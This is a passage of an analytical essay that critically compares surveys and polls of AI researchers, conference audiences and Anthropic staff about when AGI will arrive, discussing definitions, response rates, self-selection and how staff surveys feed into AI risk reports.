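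Another guess was that the questions about particular jobs made people more cautious about FAOL. The final one asked respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and anyone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for "all occupations". AI Impacts could test this by asking some people the FAOL question without the questions that lead up to it. Even if the gap then disappeared, it would be unclear which answer to trust, because thinking of the hardest case could make people too cautious or could correct a hasty first guess. The definition of FAOL does require every occupation to be automatable, so the hardest one determines the date.

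The preprint also suggests that people may think of physical work when they hear "occupations" but not when they hear "tasks". The jobs that respondents said would be automated last give this little support. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, health care practitioners with 56 and management with 49. Building trades and other manual jobs didn't reach the top five. Some of the health care answers may have referred to the physical work of surgeons or nurses, but most respondents seem to have had mental work in mind.

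If respondents took FAOL to be about adoption, they must have ignored the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" in that question but followed it in the other. Some may have done so because the economic terms "labor" and "occupation" bring employment to mind, but the published answers can't show how many did.

These suggestions mostly concern why the FAOL date is so late, but the HLMI date may also be too early for its own definition. In 2023, respondents put the 50% date for AI solving a famous unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away, and the date for proving theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals 22 years away. HLMI covers every task humans do, including research mathematics, so it should come after nearly everything else on the list, but respondents put it 24 years away. Only about 250 people answered each question about a task,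 so the exact order of these dates may be partly noise. Still, some respondents seem to have read "every task" and answered for something more like "most tasks".

When Sarma and colleagues report the 69-year difference, they describe HLMI as the ability to carry out "most human professions", which is Müller and Bostrom's definition, not the one AI Impacts used. This makes the gap look less odd than it is, because a much later date for all occupations would be natural if HLMI required only most of them.

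Wording has a smaller effect on some of the survey's other questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) on the survey's methods notes that the survey included four different questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. The dates for HLMI and FAOL vary much more with wording, and people who quote one usually don't mention the other.

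In December 2024 Ben Weinstein-Raun announced a reanalysis of the 2023 answers on the AI Impacts blog, with new charts and open-source code. Tom Adamczewski, who examined the same answers, objected to summarizing them with a single median year. He recommended showing the spread of individual forecasts and combining the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast.

The 2023 results support part of his case. "HLMI by 2047" leaves out the 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, which matters most to anyone preparing for an early arrival. It also leaves out the FAOL forecasts, which give a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Combining the two sets of forecasts would stop people from picking whichever date suited their argument. But if the questions describe one event, at least one set of answers is badly wrong, and averaging them doesn't reveal which. Publishing both sets side by side seems more honest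 for now.

### Who took part

A 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median rate was 26%, and the expected rate was about 10% when organisers invited more than 20,000 people. An ordinary response rate doesn't make a sample representative, so they also looked for signs that the people who answered were unusual.

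The survey team found no bias that would change the results much. Besides the similar response rates across groups, they point out that few respondents seemed to have a strong prior interest in the subject. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, and 10.3% about its effects on society. These figures are less reassuring than they seem, because they appear to count only the highest answer on the scale. In the preprint, 1,113 respondents, about 40% of everyone who took part, said they had thought either "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects. Without the same figure for the researchers who didn't reply, we can't tell whether 40% is high.

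Although the invitation hid the topic, people could still quit because of it once they opened the survey. In 2022, 27% of those who started didn't finish, and they had seen the topic before they left. In 2023 only 5% dropped out, so this problem was much smaller in the round with the thirteen-year jump. In both rounds, more than 90% of the people who saw a given question answered it.

The forecast date can depend on which researchers reply. In 2023, people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than everyone else. Grace and colleagues found that Asian graduates also gave significantly earlier dates than North American ones in 2016 and 2022. A round with more Asian graduates would therefore tend to produce an earlier date even if nobody had changed their mind. Neither years in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on the forecasts, so it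 probably makes little difference whether famous researchers are too busy to reply.

AI Impacts draws up a new list of authors for each round, which leaves some doubt about how far individual researchers have changed their minds. Zhang and colleagues took a different approach in their 2019 survey. They invited 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 (20%) took part. Respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to be academics. If that is also true of the AI Impacts rounds, company researchers may make up an even smaller share of respondents than of the authors invited.

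Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed some of the people who had answered the 2016 survey. As a group, they had originally put the 50% date for HLMI at 2062, and in 2019 they put it at 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so it doesn't prove that they had come to expect HLMI later. But following the same people removes one source of error, and their 2019 answers showed no sign of the move towards earlier dates that appeared in 2023. This fits the AI Impacts series, in which the date barely changed from 2016 to 2022.

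The 2024 round has the lowest response rate of the four, and its list of authors probably includes too few people from the frontier companies. Reminders and payments can't bring in the missing researchers, because AI Impacts invites only people on the list. Comparing response rates between groups wouldn't reveal the gap, since a group with too few people on the list can still respond at a normal rate.

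*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, on AI Impacts' website, describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time. The list just below that claim gives 2,778 respondents for 2023, so the claim can't be right for the number of people analysed. A sample of 1,580 is still more than enough to keep random error small. The age of the answers is a bigger limitation, because AI Impacts collected them in December 2024 and, according to Portfolio, published them in September 2026. The 2042 date is the most recent in the series, but the people who gave it had not seen any AI system released in the 21 months before it was published.

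## Informal polls in workplaces, at conferences and online

Small informal polls are much quicker than the AI Impacts surveys. Cybernews finished questioning its 103 researchers on 9 October 2026 and released the results before the end of the month. Small polls can also reach people whom AI Impacts mostly misses, such as the staff of one organisation or company founders at an event. But their organisers rarely publish a sampling frame or response rate, so it takes some work to find out whose opinions the results represent.

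### Polls of colleagues at Conjecture and METR

Conjecture (2023), an AI safety company in London, polled its staff in April 2023. Maris Sala, who ran the survey, asked when AGI would arrive and how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction. She received 23 responses from across the company's teams, 18 of which included a usable date for AGI. Of the other five respondents, one rejected the premise of the question and four left it blank. Sala didn't report how many people worked at Conjecture or whether she could link answers to names.

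She took the definition of AGI from a question on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. That definition requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and assemble a complicated model car. It therefore includes some physical work, which LEAP's definition leaves out.

Respondents drew probability curves with Metaculus's tool, and Sala read off the dates by which each person gave AGI a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of arriving. The most common 50% dates were 2030 and 2035, and all 18 lay between 2027 and 2035. Everyone gave AGI at least a 25% chance of arriving by 2030. They disagreed much more about how long it might take if progress was slow. The median 75% date was 2039, but answers ranged from 2029 to 2300.

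Even the latest 50% date given at Conjecture was twelve years earlier than the 2047 that published researchers gave in AI Impacts' survey later that year. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because HLMI covers every task and the Metaculus question covers only a few demanding ones.

Hiring probably accounts for some of it too. Conjecture's founders started the company believing that AGI might come soon, so someone who expects it in 2080 has little reason to apply for a job there. People who do join then work with colleagues who expect it soon. Their eighteen answers are therefore much less informative than answers from eighteen unconnected people would be.

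The answers about extinction show how unusual the staff were. Their median estimate was 70% for the chance that humans would fail to control AI and that this would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Nobody gave less than 10%. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median answers to similar questions were 5% or 10%, so the least worried person at Conjecture was at least as worried as a typical published researcher. (Sala's question had no time limit, which may have raised the estimates, although she suspected that most people were thinking of roughly this century.)

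On AGI dates, however, Conjecture's staff were close to the Metaculus users, whose combined forecast at the time was 2031. No company had selected the Metaculus users for their opinions, although people who forecast AI in their spare time may also lean towards early dates. Sala offered a simpler explanation: her respondents probably anchored on the Metaculus forecast, meaning they stayed close to a number they had already seen. If so, we can learn very little from the agreement, because one group had copied the other.

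Sala described the answers as "somewhat bimodal", with clusters at 2030 and 2035. Those are the round numbers nearest to the Metaculus forecast, and with only 18 people, rounding could produce both clusters. They don't necessarily reflect two schools of thought inside the company.

Publishing the result was still useful because Conjecture argues publicly about the danger of AI, and readers can judge its arguments better if they know what its staff expect and how much they disagree. The published dates also make it harder for anyone at the company to claim later that they had expected something else. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2035, all 18 people will have passed the date by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving. Because the forecasts concern the same event, this would be closer to one shared mistake than to 18 separate ones.

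METR is a research organisation that measures what frontier models can do, including the length of the tasks they can complete. Its staff have also tried to forecast that length. Testing these models makes METR's employees insiders in a way that most of Conjecture's probably were not. Nikola Jurkovic, who was an intern there, polled them about when AGI would arrive and posted the result online. More than half of METR's employees had a median date before the end of 2030, meaning they saw at least an even chance of AGI by then.

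Jurkovic defined AGI as the point at which 95% of the fully remote jobs of 2023 could be automated. Naming a year fixes the list of jobs, which would otherwise lose the easiest ones as AI took them over and become harder to automate. The definition leaves out physical work and, as Jurkovic worded it, sets no limit on cost. HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than people, so a system that could do the remote jobs at enormous expense would meet Jurkovic's definition but not that of HLMI.

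One reader asked whether the result covered nearly all METR employees, or whether "more than half" was just the share that had responded. Jurkovic replied that the method "wasn't super robust" and that the cautious wording was meant to avoid overconfidence. Jurkovic's best guess was that around 80% of employees had medians "sub 2030". (This could mean before the start of 2030 or before its end, as in the original claim.)

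The reader's question matters because a claim about more than half of all employees can hold even if many of them didn't answer. Suppose an organisation has 40 employees, 26 answer a poll, and 21 of those give a date before the end of 2030. Those 21 are more than half of the whole staff, whatever the other 14 think. But reporting the result as "81% of employees" assumes that the other 14 hold similar views to those who answered. The headline claim about METR may have held regardless of who didn't answer, but the 80% guess can't have unless nearly everyone did. Jurkovic didn't say how many people were polled, so outsiders can't check either figure.

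Another reader welcomed the poll but disliked its definition of AGI, partly because people disagree about how hard remote jobs are. Some think many of these jobs are nearly worthless and that AI could already do them, and others disagree. The 95% threshold makes this less of a problem, because everyone has to estimate when AI will be able to do some of the hardest remote jobs. Two people who disagree about whether AI can already do the easiest third will still give the same date if they agree about the hardest ones.

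The same reader also objected that remote jobs are the wrong measure of when AI will become powerful, and that it matters more when AI can substantially speed up AI research or do work relevant to national security. This objection is stronger, because AI might become very good at AI research while it still struggles with many office jobs. A date for automating 95% of remote jobs would then come too late to be a useful warning. However, the suggested replacement, "AI that substantially increases AI R&D", would need a definition of "substantially", and the reader admitted to being unsure how to provide one.

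Most respondents to both polls, in two organisations concerned with the risks of AI, expected AGI by the early or middle 2030s. The polls can't show what AI practitioners in general believed. METR's staff knew more than most people about what current models could do, but people who expect AI to become dangerous soon are more likely to want a job testing it.

### The audience at Cerebral Valley

The Cerebral Valley AI Summit is a yearly conference in San Francisco where the founders of AI companies meet investors. In November 2025 its hosts polled the audience for the first time. They collected the answers in advance and tried to guess them on stage in a quiz game (Newcomer, *12 Videos from CVAI*). The survey was anonymous, according to *What insiders really think about the AI race* (Heath, 2025), a newsletter column by a technology journalist who attended.

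Founders were the largest group of participants, followed by investors. A smaller group of other industry professionals included engineers and product leaders, and some members of the media also took part. News reports called the participants AI insiders. They knew the AI business well, but most didn't work where frontier models are built or tested.

It isn't clear how many of them answered. Heath wrote that more than 300 attendees took the survey. *AI Leaders Tout Agents & Wave Off Bubble Fears* (Renbarger, Weber and Dotan, 2025), the organisers' own account, gives 300-plus as the number of founders and investors who came to the event. If both are right, nearly everyone filled in a questionnaire before arriving, which would be remarkable. The organisers received 57 answers when they surveyed the audience at their London conference in 2026, according to Newcomer's *CVAI London*. Heath may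 have reported the attendance figure as the number of responses.

The hosts asked in what year an independent committee of experts would declare that AGI had been reached, as the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI required. The top answer was 2030, according to *What insiders anonymously think about the AI race*, The Verge's version of Heath's column. Neither company had yet announced who would sit on the committee or how it would decide. Respondents therefore had to predict both when AI would be good enough and how strict the committee would be.

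Heath thought the answer suggested "a lack of faith in model progress meaningfully improving in the near term", though he added that the complexity of the committee process might have affected it. How people interpret a date depends heavily on the audience. Heath, a journalist surrounded by founders in San Francisco, took 2030 as a sign of doubt, while a median before the end of 2030 sounded early enough to be news at METR.

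The published result doesn't really support either reading, because it gives the most popular year, not the median. A cautious audience could have produced it if a fifth chose 2030 and everyone else spread their votes over the following decades. A very optimistic audience could also have produced it if most people chose 2027, 2028 or 2029 in roughly equal numbers and 2030 came slightly ahead of each.

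Newcomer, an organiser, wrote that the "bullish audience was a bit more restrained when given anonymity", citing respondents' median forecast of $30 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2026. That was only $10 billion more than the figure of about $20 billion that OpenAI expected at the end of 2025. Renbarger and colleagues contrasted this caution with the confidence of the guests on stage.

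But most of the guests on stage were not among the people who filled in the survey. A founder invited to speak about a fast-growing company is likely to be more optimistic than the average audience member, whether in public or in private. To measure the effect of anonymity, the organisers would have had to ask the same people in both settings, or randomly assign people to one or the other. Even then, more restrained answers wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

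Newcomer highlighted the London conference respondents' answers about investment. Just over half of the 57 thought AI was in a bubble that wouldn't burst that year, and 5%, or about three people, thought the bubble was about to burst. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and co-invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, said on stage that the industry had probably reached AGI already: "You can point it at any problem and it can basically exceed human capabilities." Someone who holds this view but doubts that any committee will soon agree could have given a late date in answer to the Cerebral Valley question.

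### A corridor survey at NeurIPS

All of these polls assumed that respondents knew what AGI was. *My hobby* describes how a blogger who writes as leogao tested whether AI researchers did in late 2024. While arguing with friends about how unusual their circle was, leogao claimed that half the people at NeurIPS, one of the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents, wouldn't know what AGI was. To settle the matter, leogao went to the conference, stopped people at random and asked them what the letters stood for.

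Of the 38 people who answered, 24 (63%) could say. Leogao excluded two others who agreed to take part and then walked away, and several who refused from the start. Counting the two who walked away as failures would lower the share to 60%.

The result fell between leogao's guess and the common assumption that everyone in the field knows the term. With 38 answers, the statistical margin runs from about 47% to 77%, even if the sample was perfectly random. If exactly half of the attendees knew what AGI stood for, 24 or more of the 38 would still answer correctly about 7% of the time, so the survey doesn't quite rule out leogao's original claim. It is much stronger evidence against the idea that nearly everyone knew, because 14 failures would be almost impossible if 95% of attendees knew.

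One reader found the result implausible because companies that openly talk about AGI have published at NeurIPS for years and newspapers use the term. The reader suggested that many researchers know the term but associate it with hype, and might walk away from a stranger who brings it up. Leogao replied that only two people had walked away after agreeing to answer, and that those who couldn't answer seemed confused rather than dismissive. This defence is reasonable, but it relies on one person's impression of strangers' reactions.

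Another reader wondered whether researchers from China or India might know the idea under a different name. Leogao thought this unlikely because nearly all machine-learning research is in English, but didn't record the respondents' first languages. People can also know roughly what AGI means without being able to expand the letters, just as many people use everyday abbreviations they couldn't spell out.

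The survey didn't ask when AGI would arrive, but it helps in interpreting polls that did. If a third of a conference audience doesn't know what AGI stands for, some answers to a poll that doesn't define the term will be guesses. People who don't know the term are also likely to skip the question, so the answers will come mostly from those who already follow the debate. AI Impacts avoids most of this problem by describing HLMI in full. More researchers have probably learned the term AGI since 2024, as AI companies and the press have used it more often.

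### The Cybernews survey of October 2026

Cybernews defined AGI for its respondents as a system that can match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. The survey ran online from 1 to 9 October 2026. To qualify, respondents had to have published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, and preprints counted, according to Playtech. Anyone can post a preprint without peer review, so this requirement was much easier to meet than publishing at one of AI Impacts' six venues.

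Playtech gives these answers to the AGI question. The numbers of people are calculated from the percentages.

| Answer | Share | People | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI already exists | 22.3% | 23 | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% | 25 | 46.6% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% | 20 | 66.0% |
| Never | 3.9% | 4 | |
| All other answers | 30.1% | 31 | |

The other 31 respondents presumably include people who gave later dates and perhaps some who weren't sure. Even if all 31 expected AGI to be more than five years away, the median of the 103 answers would fall in the three-to-five-year group, between 2029 and 2031. The median could be earlier if some of the 31 gave no date.

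This is more than ten years earlier than the 2042 date from the latest AI Impacts round. One reason is that the definition is much easier to satisfy than that of HLMI. Another is that the Cybernews respondents had seen almost two more years of progress. They may also have been different kinds of researchers. The published figures aren't enough to work out how much of the gap comes from each.

Some of the answers are inconsistent. When Cybernews asked what it would take to reach AGI, 52.4% said a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% said current methods might be enough and 19.4% (about 20 people) said they were enough. But 23 people said AGI already exists, and anyone who believes that should also believe that current methods are enough. At least three people therefore gave answers that are hard to reconcile, and there could be many more.

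Of the 103 respondents, 68 said that AGI exists or will arrive within five years, and 54 said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 19 must have said both. Most of those who did may expect the breakthrough to come soon. Their dates depend on a discovery nobody has made yet, so they are less certain than forecasts that only extend the progress of current methods.

Cybernews also asked about superintelligence, meaning a system far better than the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. About 6% of respondents said it already exists. It is hard to think of a system in October 2026 that clearly meets that definition, so these respondents may have applied it loosely or answered carelessly. If so, others probably did the same with AGI, and the 22.3% may include people who were impressed by recent models and didn't check them against each part of the definition.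 Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the survey, treats the claim that AGI exists as a sign of continuing disagreement about what the term means, which seems a better interpretation than treating it as a finding about the technology.

The main weakness is recruitment. Neither Playtech nor Alliancy explains how Cybernews found its 103 researchers, how many it invited, how it checked their publications or whether their answers were anonymous. If the 103 were a random sample of published researchers, the true share who think AGI exists would probably be between 15% and 31%. That range accounts only for random sampling error, so if Cybernews posted a link and waited for volunteers, the error could be much larger, and nobody could calculate it.

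The survey's questions about risk offer a rough check on whether its sample is unusual. According to Alliancy, more than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century. In the much larger 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Cybernews's respondents therefore don't look much more or less worried than AI Impacts'. This is mildly reassuring, although "catastrophe" covers more than extinction and opinions may have changed in three years. People with typical views on risk may also have unusual views on when AGI will arrive.

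The regional mix of respondents could also have affected the Cybernews dates, since Asian graduates gave earlier dates than others in the AI Impacts surveys. Of the Cybernews respondents, 43.7% came from Europe, 26.2% from Asia and 21.4% from North America. A breakdown of the AGI answers by region would test this, but with only about 27 people from Asia, the result would be very uncertain.

The news article *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) presented the survey as a sign that unease about the pace of AI had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. In the survey, 39.2% of respondents wanted to slow the development of frontier AI, and another 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily. However, Playtech lists AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, among the respondents' fields,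 so one would need to know how many of the 103 worked on safety before concluding that the worry had spread beyond safety circles. Playtech itself warned that the survey doesn't represent a consensus of the scientific community.

### Engineers who build products

None of these polls represents working AI engineers as a profession. Engineers were a minority at Cerebral Valley, and Cybernews polled only people who had written research papers, which most product engineers never do. The survey that Yaron presented covers engineers much better, but it didn't ask which year they expected AGI. It asked only whether a leading lab would declare AGI within five years, and 67% expected that.

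The 67% is the share of respondents who expected a declaration of AGI by 2031, not the probability of AGI by then. The group's average probability for a declaration could be close to 50% if all respondents thought the odds were nearly even, or close to 67% if they were all nearly certain of their answers. Since the share is more than half, the median respondent expected a declaration by 2031.

That is close to 2030, the top answer at Cerebral Valley, although an independent committee would probably be harder to convince than a lab's own managers.

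Survey questions that give no date can make opinion look either more or less settled than it is. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey of AI researchers in which 51% agreed that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. The question gave no timescale, so the 51% could include both people who expect AGI in 2028 and people who expect it in 2200. Only 3.9% of the Cybernews respondents said that AGI could never be built. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think AGI is possible without thinking it is inevitable.

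## Employees of the frontier companies

Few respondents in the polls described so far worked at a company that trains frontier models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, polled its staff in August 2026 and received 1,334 responses, far more than the informal polls at Conjecture and METR. It published the results that October alongside a survey of the American public.

### Anthropic's poll of its staff

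*The AI Expectations Gap*, a study by Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, presented both surveys. Staff answered between 9 and 12 August. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 US adults between 11 and 23 August and weighted their answers to represent the country, according to NDTV. Respondents said when AI would be capable of each of eight tasks, from routine e-mails to a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. They also estimated the share of their current working hours that AI could cover by 2030. The figures below come from NDTV and from an Italian news report, TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*.

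| Question | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study | about 25% | about 25% |
| AI will carry out a study on its own by 2027 | about 90% | 38% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI will never be able to do a given task | at most 2% | 19% to 40%, depending on the task |
| Average share of own work AI could do by 2030 | 75% | 28% (workers) |
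| AI could do at least 80% of own work by 2030 | over half | 5% (workers) |

The two groups roughly agree about what AI can do now but disagree about how fast it will improve. About two-thirds of the staff think AI can't yet carry out a scientific study as a qualified professional would, but will be able to by 2027. This is one of the few insider forecasts that outsiders can check soon, although people may disagree about what counts as a professional study.

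Public opinion may be catching up. When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults about the Nobel-level discovery again in September, 44% expected it by 2030, up five points from August. Random sampling error would not normally produce a change that large in samples of this size.

The staff poll is hard to judge from news reports, because NDTV and TecnoAndroid paraphrase the questions and don't give a response rate, a breakdown by job or the terms on which staff answered. If Anthropic could link answers to names, some employees may have hesitated to contradict its public position. The respondents may also include many people who don't build models, since TecnoAndroid mentions productivity gains among the company's salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. A recruiter at Anthropic probably hears more about upcoming models than one elsewhere, but may know little about how researchers train them.

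A low response rate alone is unlikely to explain the gap between employees and the public. If the 1,334 respondents were only half of the staff, and only 60% of the other half expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, the figure for the whole company would still be about 76%, almost twice the public's.

### Why the answers are not AGI dates

A system could make a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry and still be unable to run a small office, so it would not meet the definition of HLMI, which covers every task. Like the 67% in Yaron's survey of engineers, the 91% is a share of people, not a probability.

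The question about their own work is closer to a question about AGI, but it has no threshold. If AI can do the work that takes up 75% of an engineer's hours, the remaining 25% may be the hardest part of the job, and AI may take decades to learn it. Staff were also judging jobs at Anthropic, most of which presumably involve a computer, so their answers don't cover jobs like nursing or plumbing, which count towards HLMI.

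Anthropic also asked staff what share of the work of building a frontier model is done by AI. The median answers were 51% now, 80% by the end of 2027 and 95% in 2030. The last figure resembles the definition of AGI that Jurkovic used at METR, under which AI can automate 95% of remote jobs, but Anthropic asked about one kind of project rather than the whole range of remote jobs. If people still have to do the last 5% of the work, they could also delay the other 95%.

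The study's most dramatic figures come from an economic model rather than from direct forecasts. The model used five of each respondent's answers, on matters such as AI's capabilities, its adoption and the difficulty of finding a new job. The median employee's answers implied US economic growth of 17.1% in 2030, compared with 5.4% for the median adult and 12.5% for 23,075 visitors to the institute's website who chose to fill in the questionnaire.

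Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts of economic growth from AI company employees, economists, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year, even though the median respondent in each group also expected AI to advance substantially by 2030. Some of the difference between the studies must come from Anthropic's model, because the public's figure was also much higher in Anthropic's study. But the model can't easily explain why employees' forecasts differed so much from the public's only in Anthropic's study. Anthropic's staff may be unusual even among AI company employees, or AI company employees may expect great technical progress but doubt that the economy will respond quickly.

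Anthropic's staff seemed to expect large economic effects when the company asked them about unemployment. Most thought the US rate would exceed 12% in 2030, compared with 4.2% at the time of the study, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report. However, 95% expected Anthropic itself to employ more people within a year.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* to learn why insiders and outsiders disagree, which a poll can't show. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier companies and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, and the other five worked at large technology companies, a startup or nonprofits.

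The team invited 182 people, and 25 (14%) agreed to take part. It found seven of them through papers on AI that improves AI, and eight through conference workshops. The other ten came through professional contacts and earlier participants. The team had asked those participants to suggest people who had thought deeply about the subject or might disagree with them.

Participants gave verbal consent, could skip any question and could review their quotations before publication. The team replaced their names with numbers and described their employers only in general terms, such as "frontier AI company". It promised to delete the recordings and, later, the transcripts. The interviews were confidential rather than anonymous, because the interviewer knew who was speaking. However, an appendix gives one doctoral student's university next to their participant number, which makes the student easier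 to identify.

The interviewer asked how AI might speed up AI research and which milestones would signal a sudden acceleration, but none of the 14 core questions was about the year AGI would arrive. Participants also gave their opinion of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from roughly AGI to superintelligence during 2027. They disagreed about timelines, but Field and colleagues don't publish a set of dates.

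Some participants volunteered a forecast anyway. A researcher at a frontier company used METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, assuming that this length doubles every four months. The researcher thought it might take five more doublings before AI could complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. Five doublings would take 20 months, which puts the date in spring 2027. This forecast is more useful than a date alone because others can check the doubling assumption long before 2027.

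Frontier company researchers mostly saw a clear path from current systems to AI that automates AI research. Academics held more varied views, and several saw major obstacles. Participants in both groups thought their surroundings had influenced them. One person who had left a frontier company said people inside had watched models improve for years and had seen the sceptics' arguments fail. A professor called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia", and a doctoral student said anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion in academia risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

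The same professor, however, saw no obstacle to AI doing the work of a doctoral student. A frontier company researcher expected change to be gradual and criticised the idea that self-improvement would begin suddenly. A table of answers by employer would make the two groups look more uniform than they are.

The interviews also show where people with different forecasts agree. Fifteen participants, including optimists and sceptics, distinguished between carrying out experiments and choosing which ones are worth doing, and they often expected choosing to be harder for AI. Two researchers who expect automated AI research in 2028 and 2045 may agree completely about coding and disagree only about AI's ability to choose experiments, which a questionnaire that collected only dates would not reveal. The interviewer could also ask what evidence would change a participant's mind. One professor named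 a 10,000-line program without a mistake.

Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. If they had been a random sample of researchers, the true share would probably be between 59% and 93%. The actual uncertainty is greater, because the team looked for people who had written or thought about the subject and deliberately included contrarians. Such a sample can show the range of arguments, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many researchers accept each one.

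The counts also depend on how the team interpreted long conversations. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve their most capable research systems for internal or government use. According to the results section, 20 people clearly addressed the question, and half of them expected companies to keep such systems internal. Another six gave more qualified answers, some of which may be included in the abstract's count. Field developed the categories alone and used Claude to sort some of the answers, so nobody measured how often two human readers would have agreed.

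### Staff surveys as safety evidence

Companies also use staff surveys to judge whether a model is safe to release. A system card is a developer's description of a new model's abilities, risks and tests. Some of Anthropic's cards include employees' estimates of how much the model helps them, because a model that greatly speeds up AI research could lead to more dangerous models sooner.

In one model's card, heavy users reported a median productivity gain of 2x and a mean of more than 3x, according to a LessWrong thread by the user wunan. The mean is higher because a few people reported very large gains. Wunan suspected that the numbers were inflated. Another user who replied didn't believe them either, citing a METR study in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

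How participants are recruited could also raise such estimates. For an earlier survey on how employees used Claude, Anthropic found 132 engineers and researchers through internal channels and direct approaches. People who like the tool and use it all day may be more willing to take part. Heavy users are a sensible group to ask what a model can do at its best, but their answers don't represent the whole company.

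In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report summarised the survey without publishing the underlying evidence. Anthropic let METR examine additional private material.

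METR (2026) decided that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the staff survey little evidence of whether the risk was high or low, because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because people judge their own productivity poorly.

In this setting, employees' interests may lead them to understate what a model can do. If they say that it can do a researcher's job, their employer may have to add safeguards or delay the model's release. A high estimate in a public poll about the future has no such consequences and may impress customers. The direction of any bias therefore depends on how the company plans to use the answers.

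### Inside knowledge and self-interest

The simplest argument for trusting employees' forecasts is that they see models before anyone else. Anthropic trained several models in 2026 that it had not released by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. One finished training in July, before the staff poll. Employees also have larger budgets for AI tools than most workers, IT之家 reports. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, estimated that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, and said its experience might show others what to expect.

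TecnoAndroid objects that if access to better models explained the gap, staff and the public would also disagree about what AI can do today. This objection is good but not decisive. An employee who has used four models in a row knows how quickly they improved, and that affects forecasts more than opinions of the latest model. The two groups may also agree about the present partly by coincidence. Some members of the public may think AI can publish a scientific study because they underestimate how hard that is, while employees may say so because they have seen a model attempt it.

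Experience with AI seems to affect people's forecasts. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to be able to do at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never used it. At Anthropic the figure was 96%. Americans in computing, engineering and science thought on average that AI could do 33% of their work by 2030, and the regular users among them said 40%. Technical work and regular use together account for only 12 points of the 47-point gap between American workers in general and Anthropic's staff. The other 35 points could come from unreleased models, better tools, selection or company culture, but the surveys can't show how much each contributes.

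Self-selection probably affects these employees' forecasts a great deal. Frontier company researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the companies. Anthropic also says publicly that extremely powerful AI is coming "far sooner than many think". As at Conjecture, people who disagree have less reason to apply or stay.

Employees may also benefit financially if others share their expectations. TecnoAndroid says the value of AI companies depends heavily on what people expect AI to do. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing a public share sale that could be the largest ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Employees who own shares would gain if investors believed in rapid progress, which gives them a motive to exaggerate. The motive doesn't show that they did, because people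 who sincerely expect rapid progress also have good reason to want shares. Most of the staff also predicted very high unemployment, which they would be unlikely to make up to reassure customers or politicians.

Former employees keep some inside knowledge but are no longer under the company's daily influence, so comparing them with current employees is a rough test of how employment affects people's views. The four former employees in the interviews had mixed views about whether the path to automated AI research was clear. This is only weak evidence that current employment makes people more confident, because the group is so small. They may also have left because they already disagreed, and their knowledge becomes outdated as companies replace the models they worked on.

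### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A better test is to give outsiders the information employees have. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published their report on 5 November. They examined test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and internal staff surveys. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they also interviewed about 15 key employees, within an agreed scope that excluded especially sensitive topics.

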